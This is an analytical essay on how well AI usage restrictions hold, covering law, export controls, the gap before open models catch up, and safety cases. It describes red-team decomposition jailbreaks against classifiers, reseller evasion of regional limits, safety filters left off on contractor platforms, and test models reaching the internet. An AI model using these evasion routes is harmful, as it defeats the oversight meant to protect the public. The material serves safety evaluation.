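A statute binds people who never accepted a company's terms, and the government can enforce it even when the developer has suffered no loss. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices and didn't need a valid model licence. Congress has since passed the Take It Down Act, a nationwide ban on publishing such images without consent.

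Henderson and Lemley prefer legislation, but it leaves gaps. The First Amendment prevents American lawmakers from banning much hate speech and disinformation. Private terms can forbid such content, so a developer's policy may be the only rule on those subjects.

The US government has used export controls to decide who may have a model. The Commerce Department issued the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and never published it in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. The order required a licence before any foreign person could have access to the models, and reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on rules about military intelligence users. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so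 the order applied to foreign engineers in California.

The order worked almost at once because Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on servers it can switch off, and people who wilfully break US export law can go to prison. Nobody had to prove that Anthropic's terms formed a valid contract with a user in Shanghai. But the order controlled users only by making Anthropic cut them off.

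Keeping the rule in a letter to one company also leaves cloud companies, resellers and customers without the notice that a published rule would give them. Prosecutors might then struggle to show that a reseller knew about the restriction.

Prosecutors pursue people who evade US controls on AI hardware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced an indictment, not a conviction, of three people accused of conspiring to send advanced servers to China. Smuggled servers are easier to trace than resold model answers because somebody has to buy, ship and install them, and customs officers can seize them. A request to Claude passes through a relay in a second, and the relay's operator may hold the only record of who sent it.

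Feldman and his co-authors call the resale of American models to China illegal and argue that the US government already has the tools to act against the sellers. Whether resale is illegal depends on how it is done. After *Van Buren*, breaking Anthropic's rule on supported regions isn't enough to count as hacking under federal law. Reselling a model that needs an export licence could be a crime, but the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 at the end of June. Resellers who pay with stolen cards, use stolen credentials or lie to obtain free credit are more exposed, because fraud and hacking laws can apply to them without any special rule about AI.

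A US prosecutor can't easily arrest a seller in Beijing's Haidian district. The people who supply American accounts, process payments or run shell companies outside China are easier to reach, and a relay needs some of them. Prosecutions could therefore make resale more expensive, but they probably wouldn't end it, since suppliers can move to other countries.

### Exclusions that have legal effect in the EU and California

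The European Union's AI Act gives some private restrictions a role in public law. It defines an AI system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. That purpose helps determine who must meet the Act's demanding rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants.

Once the high-risk rules take effect, if an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot that wasn't high-risk to rank job candidates, the employer will count as the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. Its duties will include managing the system's risks and keeping technical documentation. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to cooperate and supply information, but it won't have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

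This avoids several of the problems in American contract law. The employer's duties come from the Act, so it doesn't matter whether anyone owns the model or whether the employer clicked to accept any terms. A regulator can act even if the provider doesn't want to sue its own customer.

But the exclusion protects the provider more than it prevents the use. An employer that ignores it may have less information about the model than one whose provider welcomed recruitment, and so may find it harder to make the system safe. A provider that forbids recruitment in its policy but advertises to recruiters would have trouble relying on the ban, because sales material helps define the intended purpose.

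A provider can also try to exclude the EU altogether. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, if a developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded a model from distribution and use in the EU market, and another company still builds it into a product sold there, the second company counts as the model's provider. The guidelines don't bind courts, which make the final decision.

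Meta's licence for Llama 4 shows how a partial exclusion might fail that test. It withholds rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU, except people who use a product that contains the models. Because Meta accepts that Europeans will use Llama 4 inside other companies' products, it probably hasn't excluded use in the EU unequivocally.

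Developers can't exclude every duty this way. Under the Act, the provider of a model that poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, must assess and reduce serious risks from the model's use. The provider must still consider that people will try a dangerous use, even if the terms forbid it. Restrictions can also leave developers of open-weight models with more duties. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but under the Commission's guidelines a licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify for the exemption.

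California's AI Transparency Act makes one licence term a legal requirement. The Act covers large providers of systems that generate images, video or audio, and requires them to put a hidden disclosure in the output so that people can trace it. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the system able to add this disclosure. If the provider knows that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

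Henderson and Lemley call this a best-effort measure that gives people little incentive to comply, because they doubt the licence is enforceable. That seems too pessimistic about licensees whom the state can identify. The statute itself requires them to stop using the model after a revocation, and California's public lawyers can ask a court to enforce that duty without proving that the weights are copyrighted. The criticism is stronger for open models, because the 96 hours start only when the provider learns of the change, and a person who downloads an altered copy from a stranger may not be anyone's licensee.

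### Whether the terms mainly shift liability

Some critics suspect that developers write restrictions mainly to blame the user when something goes wrong, and the contracts around the restrictions give them reason to. Newman and Sawicki found terms attached to all 86 tools in their US study. Almost all of the terms required users to compensate the provider for certain losses, such as a copyright claim arising from the user's request. Most also stopped users from suing for negligence and capped how much they could recover. The great majority let the provider change the terms at any time.

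When the New York Times sued OpenAI in the United States for reproducing its articles, OpenAI argued in its defense that the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use". But Henderson and Lemley found no US developer that had sued to enforce its usage terms against misuse. They also tested models from providers whose policies forbade unsupervised medical, legal and financial advice, and the models didn't refuse to give it.

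Newman and Sawicki studied copyright and dispute clauses, so their results show that the contracts are one-sided but don't explain why the companies forbid hacking. There are ways besides refusing medical questions to enforce a rule that requires a professional to check the answers, though it is hard to name one that providers use.

Some restrictions do more than move blame. Fable 5's classifiers annoy paying customers, and a company that wanted only legal protection could have published the same rules without them. Anthropic also gave up Pentagon work to keep two bans it had no technical means of enforcing, when accepting the government's wording would have been a cheaper way to limit its legal exposure. The objection is much stronger for rules that a developer neither monitors nor enforces, such as most of those attached to open-weight models.

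Shifting liability can also make a restriction work. Suppose that the medicines firm could skip its pharmacist's review and save *c* dollars a year. If it has a chance *q* each year of causing a harm for which it must pay *L* dollars, the review is worth paying for when

$$qL > c$$

In an invented example, a review costs the firm $200,000 and a judgment would cost it $5 million. If the annual risk of a judgment is 1%, the expected judgment is $50,000, so the firm saves money by skipping the review. At a 5% risk the expected judgment is $250,000, more than the review costs. A clause that makes the firm pay can therefore partly substitute for inspecting it, provided that patients notice the harm and sue.

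The same clause doesn't deter somebody who expects never to pay, such as a fraudster with a borrowed identity or a state hacking group. It is also unfair to an ordinary user who owes compensation for an answer he couldn't have known would infringe a copyright. Newman and Sawicki propose that US lawmakers void some of the most one-sided terms and consider penalties for companies that keep using them. Bans on harmful uses could stay in place, since a developer can close a customer's account without an indemnity from the customer.

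## How long a restriction matters before equivalent models appear

Even if a developer fully enforces the restrictions on its own model, they may protect people only briefly, because attackers may soon be able to download an equally capable one. Toner expects this delay to last a couple of years, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect a few months at most. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and their estimates are closer to a few months.

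### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average gap at four months in May 2026. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day *t* from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available, *O*, and looked for the most recent date *s* on which the best model of any kind, *F*, was not significantly better:

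$$g(t) = t - \max\{\, s \le t : \Pr(O_t > F_s) \ge 0.05 \,\}$$

Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. Under its lenient test, an open model has caught up if it outscores the closed model in at least 5% of those samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average gap rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, against 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025. Kimi is behind under the stricter test but may count as having caught up under the lenient one.

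Epoch also measured the gap in points, which averaged 8. OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by about that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so four months understates how far behind open models are.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months for hacking alone. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in websites, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

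AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't follow a long plan.

AISI warns that how quickly open models matched February's best model doesn't predict how quickly anyone will match April's. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded. The open models it tested had only caught up with models from before those jumps.

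*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal page by yaroslavvb (2026), shows the same problem on a different index. GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 51, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. Someone deciding whether to restrict Fable 5 needs to know how long an open model will take to reach 60, which nobody can measure until one does.

Later tests suggest that the Institute was right to be cautious. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Moonshot's newest open model was "significantly below" the most recent leading models at hacking. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

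The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, is that open models trailed the best closed models in hacking by six to seven months. The best open model was then Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August. If Epoch counted back from that release, open models had matched the best closed models of January or February, which came before Mythos Preview.

| Measurement | What it covers | Gap |
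|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, open models released April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
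| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The methods differ too much for the table to show whether the gap is growing. Developers can also affect the gap, since open models probably catch up partly through distillation.

### What defenders did with the delay

A delay of a few months before equivalent models appear only helps if somebody uses the time. The best test so far is Project Glasswing, a staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps so that the first users get a head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 instead of selling it to everyone. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

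Companies that own their code used the head start well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

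CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to better techniques for directing the models, so early access doesn't account for all of it. Still, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

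Volunteers maintain much of the other software that people rely on, and they couldn't fix flaws as fast as Anthropic reported them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The backlog has grown since then. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for flaws of every severity on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives them for 2 November:

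| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 532 more flaws in a little over five months, or about 100 a month. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years to fix. The real backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are mistaken and Anthropic says it may miss fixes that maintainers don't announce.

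The number of fixes could also be lower than Anthropic's total suggests. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's own itemised list, 15 of them since September. Patrick Garrity, who did the counting, works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but he used Anthropic's data. His earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), reports that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. If that gap holds for the other flaws, fewer dangerous ones are waiting to be fixed than the headline numbers imply.

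Anthropic sells a tool that finds flaws and proposes repairs using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Companies used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, far faster than volunteer open-source maintainers worked through reports from the stronger, restricted model. Anthropic's own comparison suggests that the volunteers weren't held back by a lack of access to the stronger model. A longer delay before equivalent models appeared would have helped them, but so would more people to do the repairs.

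Even a finished repair doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. If *G* is the time until attackers have an equivalent model, the delay protects a given system only when

$$t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{fix}} + t_{\text{install}} < G$$

Firefox can get a fix for a serious bug to its users in under two months. Anthropic says a serious bug took two weeks to fix on average, and Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, found a median of 19 days between a fix becoming public and its release to users. Firefox then updates itself. But hospitals may update medical devices only at fixed times, so installing a fix can alone take them more than four months.

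Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that Mythos Preview could turn some newly published fixes into working attacks within hours, while Anthropic's public models did so much less often. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had done something similar for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. So an open model that trailed by half a year on Epoch's index could already do part of what had made Mythos Preview alarming, even though Mozilla repairs its software unusually fast. The two tests used different set-ups, and the results don't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview overall.

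Criminals are also automating attacks without waiting for an exact equivalent of a restricted model. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant found at least one attack operation that no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into a working attack.

Other staged releases provided less time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That is about as long as it took to fix one serious bug found in Anthropic's scan. LLaMA's restricted stage lasted about a week before its weights leaked. Mythos Preview's restricted stage was more effective, even though outsiders gained access through a contractor, because Anthropic kept the weights.

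### Whether the measured gap is the right one

The real gap may be longer than benchmarks suggest. Epoch gives two reasons its own estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. However, private testers often rent open models from other companies, which may run them badly and make them look weaker than they are. AISI likewise thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try to get their best performance.

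Other models may also already match a restricted model in a particular ability, even when they are less capable overall. Restricting Fable 5 did not delay the use of AI to find the flaws described in Amazon's June report on the model, because older and weaker models could find the same ones.

The price of an ability can fall much faster than the gap between the best open and closed models suggests. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These were the easier tasks, and V4-Pro did worse than an older closed model on the simulated network, so the saving doesn't extend to everything Opus 4.5 can do. But for an attacker who needs only the easier skills, the drop in price may matter more than when the best open model catches up with the best closed one.

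Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. That is shorter than the couple of years Toner suggested, and an attacker who can rent a larger open model doesn't have to wait for a small one.

A delay of months may be long enough to fix a browser's security flaws but too short to prepare for a biological attack. Neither of the hacking estimates applies to biology, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general gap of four to eight months. It also finds that models already outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any earlier vaccine, yet they took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and their makers knew which virus they were targeting.

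Some biological defences could be ready sooner than a vaccine. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, but this works properly only if nearly all of them do it, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Stockpiling protective equipment takes money and factories. Governments could start on both before any developer has a dangerous model. If they wait until one is released under restrictions, equivalent models will probably appear before the defences are ready.

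### Results that would settle it

So far, few attackers seem to have used the flaws that Glasswing found. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers exploited. This doesn't show that the delay worked, because almost all flaws go unused. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that only about 200 of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 reached the US government's list of those under attack, which is, if anything, a lower rate than two in 442.

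A better test would start from the serious flaws that Anthropic and its partners had confirmed by the end of May. Researchers could count how many of them remain on machines in use when an open-weight model completes both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, which Mythos Preview was the first model to do. If nearly all are gone, the restriction worked, even though it eventually failed to keep the ability scarce. If hundreds remain, attackers will have gained an equivalent model before defenders finished fixing them, and holding Mythos Preview back will have achieved much less than Anthropic hoped.

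The count of fixed flaws should separate Glasswing partners from organisations without early access. Microsoft issued over 5,100 security fixes in the first eleven months of 2026, or more than 460 a month, up from about 100 a month in 2025. It credits AI tools for much of the increase. Hackaday points out that someone has to test and install all of these fixes. If the organisations without early access fixed their flaws just as quickly using public models, the restricted release would have contributed little. If the partners were far ahead, that would support Toner's case for an adaptation buffer, at least in software.

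Biology has no comparable list of flaws. The nearest equivalent would be a set of indicators agreed in advance, such as the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders. Governments could check these when an open model first reaches the capability level that a developer had considered too dangerous to release.

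## What a safety claim may assume about a restriction

A developer that withholds hacking abilities from the public expects the restriction to hold at least until defenders are ready. It can set out its reasons for expecting this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard, under which the argument must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". For an AI model, the environment includes who can use it and which safeguards are running.

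In the simplest safety case, the developer argues that the model can't do serious harm, so the case doesn't depend on restrictions. OpenAI made roughly that argument for gpt-oss. If a model could do serious harm, the developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent that harm.

### Restrictions as premises

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out such an argument for an imaginary developer. Its model could help a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, to cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the model doesn't raise this risk above a set threshold, and needs three premises:

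1. The model is dangerous only because it could help novices along one known route to harm.
2. As long as the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own procedures, that help won't push the risk over the threshold.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is available.

To support the second premise, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. The testers may buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker could. Banning their accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer adds time to their recorded times instead. A separate team works out how much to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use.

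The developer then converts the delay into risk. Suppose a novice could use *Q* answers a day, and evading the safeguards for *r* answers takes *E(r)* days in total. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days of work, then

$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{without}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

In an invented example, a novice who needs 60 answers and can use two a day has a 5% chance of success after 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes 70 days, the novice needs 100 days to reach the same 5%, and many people would give up before then. This is a sensible way to credit a restriction, because it counts the delay from even an imperfect one. But experts have to estimate many of the inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

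The third premise has much less support. Clymer and colleagues point to the developer's own commitments, and add that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. This overlooks accidents inside the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the problem. About 50,000 people had this access. They had been vetted by outside vendors, many of which couldn't have screened out even an attacker with basic technical training.

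Anthropic introduced these classifiers in May 2025 and warned that the first version would almost certainly not be perfect. In its February 2026 risk report, it rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms. In August it corrected that rating to low.

### One model with two ratings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, shows how much can depend on a restriction. The two products have identical weights. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1, the public version, gives hackers no more help than the older Claude Opus 4.8, but it describes Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users, as having the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model it had released. With the safeguards off, the model wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus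 5. The test used a version of Firefox without some of its defences.

The low rating for Fable 5.1 depends on classifiers that send hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic made the same argument for Fable 5 in June. It didn't publish separate hacking scores for Fable 5.1 because the classifiers fired consistently during the capability tests. But those tests measured the model's ability, and the evidence on whether people can evade the classifiers comes from other work.

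Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to bypass the restrictions on Fable 5.1. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, and in four of those they got a working exploit after a weaker model helped them finish. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but it does not present this as a measured result. Since any attacker can use a second model, the rating depends on that expectation as well as on the classifiers.

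The ratings also don't cover every way of reaching the model. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1, but the model also powers Claude Security, which is available to all Claude Enterprise customers. Claude Security scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. Offering the model's abilities this way may be safe because customers get only a narrow tool, but a claim about vetted users doesn't establish that.

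Outside evaluators also use versions with the hacking safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models in such tests got into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. A claim that Fable is safe for the public could be true even while such incidents were happening.

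### The share of use outside the limits

If *s* is the out-of-scope share, the fraction of sessions that fall outside the limits a claim assumes, then the average harm per session is

$$H=(1-s)\,h_{\text{in}}+s\,h_{\text{out}}$$

where *h*<sub>in</sub> is the average harm of a session within the limits and *h*<sub>out</sub> the average harm of one outside them. The figures below are invented, with in-scope harm set at 1 and out-of-scope harm at 1,000.

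| Out-of-scope share | Harm from in-scope use | Harm from out-of-scope use | Average harm per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

Both kinds of use do equal total harm when *s* is 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. When *s* is 1%, making every in-scope session harmless would only reduce the average harm from 11 to 10. A developer that tests only in-scope use could therefore report steady improvements while missing most of the harm.

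The share of use that evades a restriction has to be worked out separately for each restriction. A programmer in Shanghai who buys Claude access from a reseller evades Anthropic's regional limits, but fixing a web page there does no more harm than fixing one in Paris, so even a large share of such use could matter little to a claim about weapons. Sessions in which someone gets past the biology classifiers are probably a tiny share of the total, but they could account for most of the harm.

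Measuring *s* is hard because the provider doesn't count people who evade a restriction. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. If that was 90% of the accounts breaking its rules, it missed about 1.3 million, and if it was 10%, it missed more than 100 million. Anthropic also received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which gives some idea of how often it bans accounts wrongly. It has no equivalent figure for the violators it misses, because they have no ban to appeal.

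People who evade a restriction also aren't a random sample of users, because evasion takes effort and the people who most want a forbidden ability will try hardest. Suppose 1,000 people evade a restriction, of whom 990 are ordinary users who each do 1 unit of harm and ten are dangerous users who each do 1,000. A stricter check stops 900 of the ordinary users and none of the dangerous ones. The number of evaders falls by 90%, but total harm falls only from 10,990 to 10,090, or about 8%.

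### How to put a bound on the share

A provider could start by buying access to its own model from resellers. It could send an unusual but harmless phrase through each one, then search its logs for the phrase to find the reseller's account. If it bought from 40 resellers and had already flagged the accounts behind ten, its monitoring would be catching about a quarter of them. The number of reseller accounts would then be about four times the total it had flagged.

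Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch. The estimate would probably be too low here, because a reseller that advertises openly is easy both to buy from and to detect. Outsiders can also make the purchases, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested what resellers supply, but they would need the provider's help to search the logs. On a cloud platform, the cloud company might have to do the search, which would be impossible if it had kept no logs.

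An outside team could try to pass identity checks, as Clymer and colleagues propose. The testers should be free to pay a broker, where that is legal, and for a vetted programme they could try to enrol an invented company. Anthropic said in 2025 that it examines an organisation's legitimacy, compliance and information security before exempting its users from the biological-weapons classifiers, so an invented company would be a good test. A run of failures proves less than it seems to. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is about

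$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be 3%, and an attacker who tried 100 times at that rate would almost certainly get in. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures. The result is only a chance of getting in, so to estimate the share *s*, the provider would also need to know how many people try.

Auditing randomly chosen platform customers could directly measure the share in breach, whereas investigating only flagged accounts reveals little about the rest. If auditors checked 300 random customers and found no breach, then by the same formula probably fewer than 1% are in breach. Large customers account for more sessions, so auditors would have to check a larger proportion of them. Anthropic's contract for Amazon Bedrock already requires customers to answer reasonable questions about their use of Claude. Audits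 would suit a rule requiring human review of medical advice, because that review leaves no trace in the logs, but they wouldn't catch a shell company with convincing false records.

Records of how long past breaches went unnoticed also help. If new gaps in the safeguards open at a rate of *λ* a year and each lasts *D* years before anyone finds it, then on average *λD* gaps are open at any time. With two new gaps a year lasting six months each, the average is one.

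Anthropic's classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months. The Next Web also reports that the route contractors used to reach Mythos Preview, probably in the leak that Bloomberg described, stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April. According to a letter from US Representative Casar's office, the earliest test incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began looking for such incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

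These periods understate the true average because the list includes only known gaps. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice others, since its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing before anyone noticed. Anthropic said that finding the contractor gap made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Its record may look worse than its rivals' mainly because it published more; The Next Web found nothing comparable from any other developer.

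### Assuming no restriction, or crediting what people have tested

The sceptics' arguments imply that a safety claim should assume a model has no restrictions, which means setting *s* to 1 in the formula. Nobody then has to estimate how many people evade the limits. Applying this rule to Fable 5.1 wouldn't automatically justify withholding it, since Anthropic puts even Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers for hacking risk. But Anthropic evidently thought the model was strong enough to need extra safeguards before the public could use it.

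Under this rule, a company that spent a year improving its classifiers would get the same rating as one with none, so it would have less reason to improve them. Clymer and colleagues also worry that an overly conservative evaluation will "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

The other rule is to credit a restriction only with the protection that tests have shown. This rewards better safeguards, but the developer usually chooses the testers and decides how long they get. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of testing is less than two weeks of full-time work, while Clymer and colleagues count an attempt to cause large-scale harm as serious only if somebody spends more than two weeks on it. Anthropic had other tests as well, but a popular model will face far more people than any test includes. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's August risk report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better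 at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other testing, and doubts that the Institute is close to the limit of what is possible. A safety claim should therefore assume somewhat less protection than the tests found.

The tested rule seems right for a hosted model if someone can see how people use it and block their access. Where nobody can, a claim should assume the restriction has failed unless it is part of the model itself. Either way, the developer should publish a rating for the model without safeguards, as Anthropic did in September, so that readers can see how much the safety claim depends on the restriction. The table applies these rules to each arrangement.

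| Where the model runs | What a claim may credit | What it should not credit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Classifiers, as far as outsiders have tested them; identity checks, as a cost to evaders | Regional limits, as a barrier to determined users |
| Third-party platform | The same classifiers, if someone has tested them there; account monitoring, if someone keeps the logs and checks them | Conditions that leave no trace in the logs, unless audits support them |
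| Programme for vetted customers | A smaller and better-known group of users | The safeguards that the programme removes; the assumption that only approved people use the logins |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Classifiers that run outside the model | Trained refusals, unless someone has tested the customer's version |
| Customer's isolated network | Trained refusals, against casual misuse | The usage policy, because only the customer can see a breach |
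| Public weights | Missing knowledge, up to the tested cost of restoring it | Trained refusals, classifiers and licence terms |

OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss follow this logic for public weights. The customer on an isolated network may well keep its word, but a safety claim that assumes it will depends on trusting that customer, and the developer should say so.

The attacker also affects what a safety claim may assume. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in 2025, it described its weight security as a defence against thieves who don't work for a state. A claim based on that security shouldn't cover a government that might steal the model and run it without classifiers. Someone assessing the risk from such a government should assume that no restriction will hold, even if the model is hosted.

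### When a claim should lapse

Clymer and colleagues have their imaginary developer keep testing after release. If the tests predict that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. They chose a month as a placeholder. In their simulation, which also uses example figures, a universal jailbreak appears and defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold because novices need time to make progress. The developer must therefore satisfy

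$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{fix}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

If the threshold is three months away and the fix takes one month, the developer has less than two months to notice the problem. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its classifiers were off for contractors, though the two periods aren't directly comparable because that gap affected only a limited group. The continuous testing that Clymer and colleagues describe might also have missed the gap if the testers used only the public product.

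Three months would be far too long for many cyberattacks, which can do damage within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats for future work. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids, Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. That is sensible, but a claim that the public can't use the model for such attacks should lapse as soon as the severity is confirmed, and return only after someone has tested the fix.

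A claim should also lapse when the developer changes what it tested. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers were designed to block, so evidence about Fable 5 doesn't automatically carry over. A claim about a new group of users needs separate evidence. Anthropic has replaced the single level of access in its programme for security professionals with three tiers that include Mythos 5.1, and each tier will have its own out-of-scope share and level of possible harm.

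Some failures give no warning, so a claim should also have an expiry date. A developer could let it lapse after, say, three months without a new outside test. The right period depends on how quickly the threat could do harm, and testing every quarter would be expensive for a small company. A claim about what a restriction keeps from attackers should also expire once they can download an equally capable model, even if the restriction still works.

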